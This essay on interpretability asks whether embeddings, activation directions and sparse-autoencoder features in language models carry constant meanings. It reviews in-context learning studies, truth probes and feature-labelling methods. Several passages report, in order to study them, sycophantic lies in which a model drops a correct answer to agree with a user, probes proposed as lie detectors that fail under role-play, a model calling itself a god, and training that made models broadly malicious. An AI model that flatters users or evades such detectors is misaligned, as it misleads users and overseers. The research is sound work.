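The argument is weakest where it infers that vectors of the same type must have the same type of meaning. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token embedding, and both have the same number of entries, yet being the seventh word in a text is not part of what "coffee" means. So a vector can have the right format without being a meaning. The fact that attention takes in vectors and outputs vectors doesn't show that they are all meanings either. Similarly, multiplying a price in dollars by an exchange rate gives a price in euros, but the exchange rate is not an amount of money, even though all three are single numbers.

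The case against eliminativism has the same gap. Grindrod argues that if token embeddings only record past use, and so are not meanings, then the vectors that attention makes from them cannot be meanings either. An eliminativist can agree that token embeddings are not meanings but deny that this rules out the vectors made from them. On this view, the token embedding is the grab-bag, and meaning comes from what the layers do with it.

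A better argument starts from the residual stream, where the token embedding remains one term in the sum that makes up every later vector. This connects it more closely to the contextualized embedding than a shared format does. But the position vector is also a term in that sum, and later layers can add or subtract so much that little of the token embedding remains visible.

Grindrod's evidence for the token embeddings is more persuasive than the argument from format. In one version of BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" are "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow", with "bike" a little further down. In some multilingual models, the nearest neighbours of a word are often its translations. Token embeddings also behave roughly as literal meanings should. One group of researchers, reasoning that idioms take a word further from its standard meaning, found that the distance between a word's token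 embedding and its contextualized embedding helps predict whether someone is using the word idiomatically.

It works less well for "rock". The word's neighbours in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk", so its token embedding lies between geology and music, but speakers don't use the word to mean something in between. A minimalist would normally say that these are two words with the same spelling, each with its own literal meaning, but the model has one embedding for both. Grindrod finds this counterintuitive too, and suggests that the vector might somehow record that the word is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which a classifier could detect from a single vector whether a word had several senses, though the experiment used static vectors from outside a transformer. If token embeddings do the same, the embedding for "rock" contains information about both meanings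 and the context determines which one applies, so the embedding is more like a rule for arriving at a content than a content itself.

So the constant vector carries information about meaning, and for "horse" it may even come close to something a speaker could mean. But this doesn't show that the vector is a meaning in every case.

### Giving familiar words new neighbours

An ordinary sentence changes a word's vector within limits set by training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, used lists of common words in an artificial order to test whether a prompt could replace what the model had learned about a word in training.

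Researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving one square horizontally or vertically at each step and writing down the word there. If "apple" is next to "car" and "car" is next to "bird", the list might begin "apple car bird car". The model, Llama-3.1-8B, received only this list. The researchers averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most.

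With enough of the walk in the prompt, the plot at layer 26 looked like the grid. In another experiment the words stood on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. At layer 6 the two fruits were still close together, as one would expect from their ordinary meanings, but by layer 26 they were at opposite ends of the plot. A number for the fit between vectors and grid is the Dirichlet energy,

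$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, |h_i - h_j|^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. It is low when neighbours have similar vectors. As the list grew longer the energy fell, and shortly after it reached its minimum, the model became much better at predicting words that the walk could legally visit next. Simply remembering pairs from the list would have produced a different learning curve.

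The neighbours of "apple" in the upper layers depended on a randomly generated list, which is a clear failure of relational invariance. If nearest neighbours capture a word's meaning, as Grindrod holds, then the list changed the meaning of "apple".

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with the days of the week, which Llama normally arranges in a circle from Monday to Sunday, but placed them on a ring in a scrambled order. At layer 21, the two main directions of variation still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The ordinary arrangement therefore persisted and remained more prominent, even though the model's predictions followed the scrambled order when the list was long enough. We can't tell as easily whether the original arrangement of the unrelated words persisted, because the plot shows only two directions, and some of what makes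 "apple" a fruit may lie in the others.

Part of the grid could also have arisen simply because attention mixes earlier words into each vector. In a random walk, the word just before "car" is always one of its neighbours, so the average of many vectors for "car" contains a little of "apple" and a little of "bird". The same is true of every word, so neighbours will tend to resemble one another even if the model doesn't use the grid as a whole. Park and colleagues have some evidence that the model does use it, since altering the vectors along the plotted directions changed how well it predicted the next step, but the task was still to continue the walk.

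In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the new arrangement for anything else. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13B on grids and straight lines of words, and found the same rearrangement as before. In their first test, they changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued with a legal word when the walk began their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens and an instruction. The vectors fitted the grid equally well in both conditions.

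In the second test, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and then gave a new word to apply it to. The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Picking any neighbour seen in the walk would have scored around 30% on the easier rule of one step down. Accuracy was typically far higher when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, and some models passed 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the obstacle. Measurements inside the models suggest they did poorly because the words' vectors fitted the grid less well once the words appeared in the examples instead of the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the rearranged representations "largely inert".

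GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better with words on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini versions tested on an easier task, in which the prompt stated the coordinates, solved it almost perfectly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them.

These results partly undermine and partly support the argument from constancy. A strict version of premise 1 would require a word's relations to other words to hold in every prompt, but a prompt can overturn them. However, the relations that the walk created faded within the same prompt when the format changed. They failed the argument's test of recurring in varied settings far more quickly than the ordinary order of the week did. A list of coordinates gave the same words new roles that the models could often use, so this fading is not a general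 limit on what prompts can do.

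## Whether one direction marks one concept in every prompt

A word's whole vector changes a lot from prompt to prompt, but its value along a single direction, like the drink direction in the toy model, might still correspond to the same concept in every prompt. The linear representation hypothesis makes this seem plausible, but researchers use that name for at least three claims, as Park, Choe and Veitch point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023).

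The subspace claim is that a concept is a difference between vectors. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives a vector roughly parallel to the one from "man" to "woman", and this shared direction represents the concept of male versus female. The measurement claim is that a linear probe can read a concept off an activation. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as those from French and English passages. It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from an activation $h$ and converts the score into a probability, and researchers treat the vector $w$ as the direction for French. The intervention claim is that adding a multiple of some vector to the activation switches the output from English to French without changing anything else about the output.

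A direction could satisfy one of these claims and not the others. For example, if most of the French training passages are about men, a probe can learn to rely partly on maleness. It will then misjudge French passages about women, even if the arrows between French and English words are perfectly parallel. A probe that is accurate in every prompt would show trigger invariance, and a vector that steers the same way in every prompt would show effect invariance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Premise 1 doesn't specify which representations count as the same either.

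### Where the constancy is a theorem

There is one place in the model where the three claims provably fit together, the step from the last vector to the next word. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the vector that the model computes at the end of prompt $x$, and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding matrix's vector for word $y$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as anything that can vary in isolation, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Pairs of words that differ only in that respect pick the concept out. The unembedding matrix represents concept $W$ linearly if there is a vector $\bar\gamma_W$ such that, for every pair,

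$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0$$

The length $\alpha$ may differ between pairs, but the direction may not. Now take any prompt and compare the probabilities of "queen" and "king". Dividing one by the other cancels everything they share, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$$

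So if the arrows are parallel, the same direction measures the model's leaning towards female words in every possible prompt, in French as well as in English. This is the closest thing to a proof of premise 1. But the direction stays the same because the unembedding matrix is a fixed table, like the token embeddings, and the result concerns the choice of the next word. Park, Choe and Veitch don't extend it to activations in the middle layers, where researchers look for directions that mark what a prompt is about or whether a statement is true.

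Steering needs the other kind of vector, which belongs with the $\lambda$s. An example is the difference between the $\lambda$s of "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". Switching between these prompts changes the odds of female words without changing the odds of French words. To change only the concept $W$, the steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ must have a dot product of zero with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every concept $Z$ that can vary freely alongside $W$.

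How the measuring vector and the steering vector relate depends on what counts as an angle in the space, and training doesn't determine that. Suppose that $\bar\gamma$ is (1, 0) for female and (0, 1) for French, and that a prompt has $\lambda$ = (2, 3). The dot products are 2 and 3. Now leave the female direction where it is, move the French direction to (1, 1) and change $\lambda$ to (2, 1). The dot products are still 2 and 3, and if every other vector changes by the same recipe, the model gives exactly the same probabilities for every prompt. Yet the cosine between the two concepts has gone from 0 to 0.71. In general, any invertible matrix $A$ can replace each $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ as long as $A^{-\top}$ replaces each $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, and no test of the outputs could tell the difference. (*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) mentions a theorem about which linear properties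 survive among models that behave alike, which matters for whether behaviour can single out one meaning.)

To choose among these geometries, Park, Choe and Veitch require that concepts which can vary freely of each other be perpendicular. They also assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you next to nothing about whether it refers to a man. The two together lead to what they call a causal inner product,

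$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ records how the entries of the unembedding vectors vary together across the vocabulary. With this in place of the ordinary dot product, the measuring vector and the steering vector for a concept become the same vector. The requirement doesn't lead to a unique answer, though. It leaves one free number for each dimension of the space, and they set all of these to 1 without claiming a principle for it.

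Their tests used the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 27 concepts, among them verb forms, capital letters and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation of a thing to its part, the vectors between paired words lined up much better than vectors between random words. The French–Spanish direction, which they computed from word pairs alone, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia. After the prompt "Long live the", adding a little of the male–female vector moved "queen" to the top of the list of next words, and adding more pushed "king" out of the top five.

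Most of the 27 directions were also nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this kind of orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The steering results are more convincing because steering changes what the model writes.

### Antonyms in the weights and in activations

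Should concepts be perpendicular at all? People who rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel tend to call the same things soft and kind. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these associations in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models. They took ten pairs of antonyms for each scale (such as "kind" and "cruel"), scaled the difference between each pair to length 1 and averaged the ten:

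$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{|a_j^+ - a_j^-|}$$

The cosine between this direction and the embedding of "winter" gives winter a place on the scale. In a survey, 1,750 people had rated words on the same scales. For each of the 28 scales, the correlation between cosines and ratings across 301 words was between 0.3 and 0.7.

This result is some of the best evidence for premise 5, because token embeddings are weights and no prompt is involved. But the directions match people's ratings only loosely. A correlation of 0.7 means that the direction accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 means less than a tenth. The scales are also correlated with each other in the model, much as they are in people. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" in the embedding table made the model more likely to call winter kind, and such side effects were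 generally larger when the cosine between the two directions was larger. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline removed this overlap by applying the transformation behind the causal inner product, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%, so a geometry designed to keep concepts separate matches people's associations less well than the original one.

A prompt can change how antonym directions relate to one another. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about some 9,500 common words under different opening instructions, such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and rebuilt the antonym directions under each. With no opening instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative had almost no correlation with its position between good and bad (0.02). When the model answered as a liberal, words on the liberal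 side also tended to be on the good side (0.75), and when it answered as a conservative, words on the conservative side did (0.79). Many other relationships stayed the same. In every role, "lawyer" remained close to "attorney", and the kind–cruel direction remained close to good–bad.

This is another failure of relational invariance, like the one the random walk produced for "apple", but here a single ordinary sentence caused it. It doesn't show that a fixed direction gives wrong readings, because each prompt had its own liberal–conservative direction. Testing that requires fitting a direction once and keeping it while the prompt changes.

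### A factuality direction that changes sides

Researchers have tried this most with the concept of truth. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a simple linear probe could separate true statements from false ones across quite different topics. If that held in every prompt, someone could use the probe as a lie detector. It would also be a strong example for the argument from constancy, because true statements share no words that could explain why the probe classifies them alike.

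In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a factuality direction in the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion weights). They built sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. This let them see how the model represents even answers it would never give. They then used logistic regression to find the direction that best separated correct from incorrect answers to the generic questions.

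The researchers first fitted a direction for factuality on questions without any preceding text. It cleanly separated right from wrong answers to new questions. They then added a short exchange before the questions, in which the user announces that today is opposite day and the model says the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. After that exchange, wrong answers scored as more factual than right ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way.

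An obvious explanation is that the regression had found something like "the answer expected here", which is normally the true answer. The direction was therefore fitted again with opposite-day versions of the questions in the training data, so that it had to mark "Antarctica" as false even in a prompt that called for that answer.

To summarize the readings, they used a margin score. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along the direction, with $a^+$ the correct answer and $a^-$ the incorrect one. Then

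$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big]$$

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative total means that the wrong answers score higher overall than the right ones along the direction.

They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, which it had not. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. As each conversation went on, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but fell below zero for questions on the conversation's topic. This happened at every layer where they could reliably find the direction, starting about a third of the way up the model.

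The model's own answers changed too. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Questions about | No preceding text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
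| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

An answer to the consciousness questions counts as correct if it denies that the model has experiences, though some philosophers would dispute that denial. This is one reason for including the chakras conversation, where the right answers are less open to argument and the model gave none of them.

Several variations help to show what drives the flip. Holding a similar conversation with Gemma itself, instead of replaying one, had much the same effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one of which insisted that it was conscious while the other denied it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. Adding a turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticizes its earlier replies brought the readings part of the way back. But stories did much less. After the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside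 the sun, the readings for questions about it hardly moved, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them only somewhat more. Size mattered as well, with a weaker flip in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion one. (That may only be because the smallest model makes less of a long context.)

The evidence is still narrow. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own questions. They saw the same flip on opposite day in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but it scored close to chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so those questions could not show a flip. They also note that asking the question might shift the readings, and that they have not found the mechanism.

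### Did the model change its mind?

A truth direction's reading for a sentence should change when the context bears on whether the sentence is true, and only then. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models sentences about a picture that the models couldn't see. Whether "The children are wet" is true depends on the picture, so the sentence's reading should rise after the premise "Four children are playing in some water." The readings generally did respond to such premises, but they also shifted after unrelated sentences and after premises made of random characters.

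The scripted argument counts against the idea that Gemma treated the talk of chakras as evidence, with the direction still marking truth and only the model's verdict changing. Evidence accumulates, so a model weighing both sides should have settled somewhere in between, but the readings reversed at each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role the model is playing. The direction would then mark what a speaker in that role would affirm, which bears on whether the constant thing is a meaning or a rule.

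### Did the probe find the wrong direction?

A probe can easily respond to something that only accompanies truth, as opposite day showed. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes and found this problem in all of them. In one test, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but has the wrong brackets, while "[11]" has the right brackets but is wrong. Nearly every probe tended to rate answers like "[11]" as more truthful. They had learned to detect whether an answer followed the user's instructions, presumably because the honest answers in their training data also followed instructions.

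Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, along with questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. They tested it on models playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and Ptolemaic astronomers. For each question, they placed the true answer and the role's false answer after the same opening instruction, so that the probe couldn't infer the label from the instruction. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe scored 0.976, while two of the earlier probes fell to 0.438 and 0.328. Across three models, including the Gemma model that Lampinen and colleagues used, the new probe never scored below 0.900.

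This is good evidence that some of the reported failures come from the probes rather than the models. It is less clear whether it explains the flips in the consciousness and chakras conversations. Lampinen and colleagues took much the same precaution by adding the opposite-day questions, and their direction still flipped. The new probe has been tested only on single questions after a one-line role, not on a long conversation in which the model has already spoken as a god. It also reads the activation at the end of the answer, while theirs read it at "Yes" or "No", so the two results differ in more than one respect.

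Von Klinski and colleagues defined truth by what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, and they dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. On their data, a direction for truth and a direction for "what the assistant would normally say" would score the same, so the success doesn't show which of the two they found.

### Is there an invariant direction to find?

For any one question, a direction $w$ scores the correct answer above the incorrect one if $w \cdot (h^+ - h^-) > 0$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the activations for the correct and incorrect answers. For example, if the difference $h^+ - h^-$ is (2, 1) before a conversation and (−1, 2) after it, the direction (1, 0) gives 2 and then −1, so it flips, but (0, 1) gives 1 and then 2, so it is right both times. Every direction that worked before would fail afterwards only if the difference turned into an exact opposite,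 such as (−2, −1). So the flip that Lampinen and colleagues found doesn't prove that Gemma has no invariant truth direction. They had already seen a flip on opposite day, and they found a direction that didn't flip there just by adding examples to the training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this point with more cases. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But all five did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model gives up its correct answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement is the unexpected one. A single probe trained on everything together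 did well on everything, so these failures don't show that the model has several unconnected notions of truth. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist.

The general direction may not show much. Suppose that in some model, true and false statements about cities differ only along (1, 0), and true and false sums differ only along (0, 1). Nothing in this model represents truth in general, but a probe trained on cities and sums together would find the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which true statements score higher than false ones in both sets. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for many more such combinations. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specialized ones. If so, a probe's reading can stay constant across many prompts even though no single state in the model is responsible for it.

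A combination of this kind works for the cases that went into it, with no guarantee for the next one. That favours the view that truth directions are invariant only over a range of contexts, and a good deal of other evidence fits. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found several edges of the range in Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Layer.** Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost perfectly backwards. From the middle layers on, it handled both.
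- **Difficulty.** At layer 25, a probe trained on counting cities in lists of two scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there, but in another direction.
- **Wording.** Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement gave a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Different wordings of that question gave very similar directions.

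The last result needs some care because cosine depends on the geometry here too. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on another's data. A version that gave less weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary explained 98%. Two probes can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still detect the same thing. But Poulis and colleagues also tested probes trained on one wording on the other, and for simple facts the scores dropped sharply at some layers.

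Studies that give models a role disagree about how much the role changes a truth probe's readings. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee trained probes on uncontroversial statements without giving the model a role, then applied them to 360 disputed statements on topics such as election fraud and climate change. The readings shifted towards the views of whichever party's supporter the model was playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller shifts when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures. The roles changed what the model said but had little effect on how the probe scored false claims that the character's contemporaries believed, such as, for Darwin, the claim that an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether carries light. These claims did score somewhat higher with the role than without it, relative to other falsehoods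 on the same topics.

Both results could be right. A model has seen many texts that treat the aether as a mistake, while texts about election fraud contradict one another, so the role could have more effect on claims about election fraud. The two studies also read activations at different points. Sturgeon, Africa and Black put the statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last word, before the model had taken a turn. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee read it at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, where it might reflect what the model is about to write. Neither difference explains the chakras conversation, though, because its claims are not evenly disputed and the answers were already supplied with the questions.

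In the Darwin study, changing the weights had a larger effect than giving the model a role. Training models on harmful advice until they became broadly malicious moved false claims that denied or excused atrocities 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training a model on a historical character's replies moved that character's false beliefs only 0.05 of the way. The malicious training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the old one. This gives premise 5 some support. The weights determine where a truth direction lies and over which prompts it holds, even if it fails on some.

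### Pushing along the direction

The evidence so far concerns reading a direction, but Premise 2 also says that a constant state makes the same contribution each time, so moving activations along a direction should have the same effect in every prompt. When Schouten and colleagues moved a model's activations for a premise along a truth direction, the readings for sentences that followed from the premise tended to move as well. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences.

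The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found did badly on this test. They added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions, and measured the gap in log-probability between a correct and an incorrect answer. Specialized directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, but the general direction, which predicts truth across the most contexts, narrowed it by 0.07, making the model slightly less likely to favor the correct answer. These effects are small, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions tested factual knowledge while the general direction also had to cover flattery.

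Lampinen and colleagues found a more dramatic failure, in which a direction's effect reversed. They fitted a direction to predict, from the token just before the answer, whether the model would say yes, and then pushed the model's activations along it. With no preceding text, the push made "yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On the consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation.

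This result shows that adding a fixed vector to a model with fixed weights can have opposite effects in two prompts. Nothing went wrong in the consciousness conversation, so testing the vector there alone would not have revealed this. The vector was not the factuality direction from their main experiment, which they read only after an answer was in place, so the result doesn't show what that direction does.

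## Features that fire on the same thing across prompts

A sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each of its thousands or millions of features responds to. A feature has trigger invariance if it responds to the same thing in every prompt, regardless of how it affects the model's output.

### How a feature gets its label

Nobody can read through millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software collects passages on which the feature is active, typically the ones where it is most active. A second language model reads them and writes a short description of what they share, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on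 new passages. The correlation between the predictions and the actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

As another check, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 if the label had nothing to do with the passage to 3 if it fitted the highlighted words cleanly. Strong activations fitted their labels very well, but weaker ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, so they were not a typical sample.

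These ratings measure only half of trigger invariance. Write $F$ for "the feature is active on this passage" and $C$ for "the passage is about the subject on the label". Then

$$\text{specificity} = P(C \mid F), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(F \mid C)$$

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about coffee, and a coffee feature is active on 100 passages, 95 of which are about coffee. The feature's specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is only 9.5%, and someone who reads only the passages on which it is active will miss the other 905 about coffee. Premise 1 requires both numbers to be high, because a state that recurs across varied prompts has to be present when its subject is.

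Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure. It is difficult to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept, and a feature may track something narrower than its label, in which case its failure to fire on some of those texts is not really an error. They settled for a spot check, which is one of the most striking results in this area.

### One subject in many forms

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a test using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In all six languages, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of the roughly 34 million features in the dictionary. The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder that produced the dictionary was trained only on activations from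 text. The autoencoder therefore could not have learned to link the pictures to the sentences, so Claude itself must produce similar activations for both.

Some features in the same model respond to things that can't be identified from any particular word. One was active at the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active for division by zero and for invalid inputs, so it seems to represent errors in code. Another feature responded to addition. It was active on the function name "bar" when the prompt defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when the prompt defined it as multiplying them. It was active even when "bar" only called a second function that did the adding. The prompt determines what "bar" means here, while the feature consistently responds to addition. This is about as close as trigger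 invariance comes to the original idea that the weights hold a meaning and prompts merely activate it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, again with only a few features active at a time. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It was active on 36 + 59, and also in a list of scientific references, at a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), the year the model was about to predict. The number 1959 does not appear in the citation and has to come from what the model learned in training, so this feature supports premise 5 better than one that merely recognizes a name.

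Examples like these don't show how common such features are, and Lindsey and colleagues say that they present their successes. In the first of their two counts, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three.

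For the second, they took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, and listed every feature that was active anywhere in each version. With $A$ and $B$ for the lists from two languages, the overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each version activates 300 features and they share 100, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. Nobody picked these features in advance, so the count avoids the selection problem. But it is coarser, because it treats a feature as shared even if the feature is active on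 quite different words in the two versions.

Representations shared across languages don't seem to depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports on models retrained on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations appeared even in models trained with no English or no dominant language.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a recent finding that writing a language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of language-associated features than writing it in its usual script. A feature labeled "Russian text" might therefore be responding to the Cyrillic alphabet, so a label can name the wrong one of two things that usually occur together. The finding is not evidence against the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to the bridge in several scripts.

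The SAE's training text also affects which features it finds. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English weakly represent what languages have in common, or lose it altogether. The model may therefore represent a subject the same way in several languages even if such an SAE has no feature that fires on it in all of them.

### When the trigger is the wording

Words with two senses are a good test of whether a feature tracks a word's meaning or the word itself. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same sense in both sentences, while in the other half it has different senses, such as the space that astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. For each sentence,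 they recorded which feature was most active at the word. If features track meanings, the top feature should be the same for both sentences when the word's sense is the same, and different when the sense is different.

The table gives the results for three SAEs that other groups had released to the public.

| Model the SAE belongs to | Same top feature when the sense is the same | Same top feature when the senses differ |
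|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% |

In Gemma, the fact that a word has the same top feature in two sentences is almost no evidence that it means the same thing in both. The SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2 did a little better, but even the best classified only about 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Features often stay the same across sentences in these results, but much of that constancy reflects the word's spelling, which the token embedding already encodes.

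The test may be too strict, because it uses only the most active feature, and the sense of "space" could show up in the second or the tenth. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature sometimes reflects something unrelated to the word's meaning. They also found that features separated the senses better from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 onwards, which is consistent with attention gradually mixing in the context.

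Ronge and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could tell from the labels which features fire on the word and which fire on the subject. They used three features from neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, all with "coffee" in their labels.

| Label | Active on | Not active on |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | "coffee", whatever surrounds it | "portafilter", "crema" |
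| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" | "Africa" in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | "poison" in "cup of poison" | "coffee" by itself |

The first feature is the most constant of the three and also worked in German and Japanese. The second depends on context, but as its label would lead you to expect. The third responds to whatever comes after "cup of" or "drank". In ordinary text that is nearly always a drink, so the label sounds right and would probably pass a test on such text. It takes an odd phrase like "cup of poison" to show that the feature responds to what follows those words, whether or not it is a drink.

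A fourth feature, in a later layer, has the label "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin". Its trigger seems to be the letters "coff". A feature for Morocco is also active on "morsel" and "morals".

Labels were no better at distinguishing similar features. Layer 18 has five features for coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label. The intended feature was the one that responded most for only two of the five lists. The terms for "references to coffee and its cultural significance" scored 1.09 on their own feature and 4.16 on the general coffee feature.

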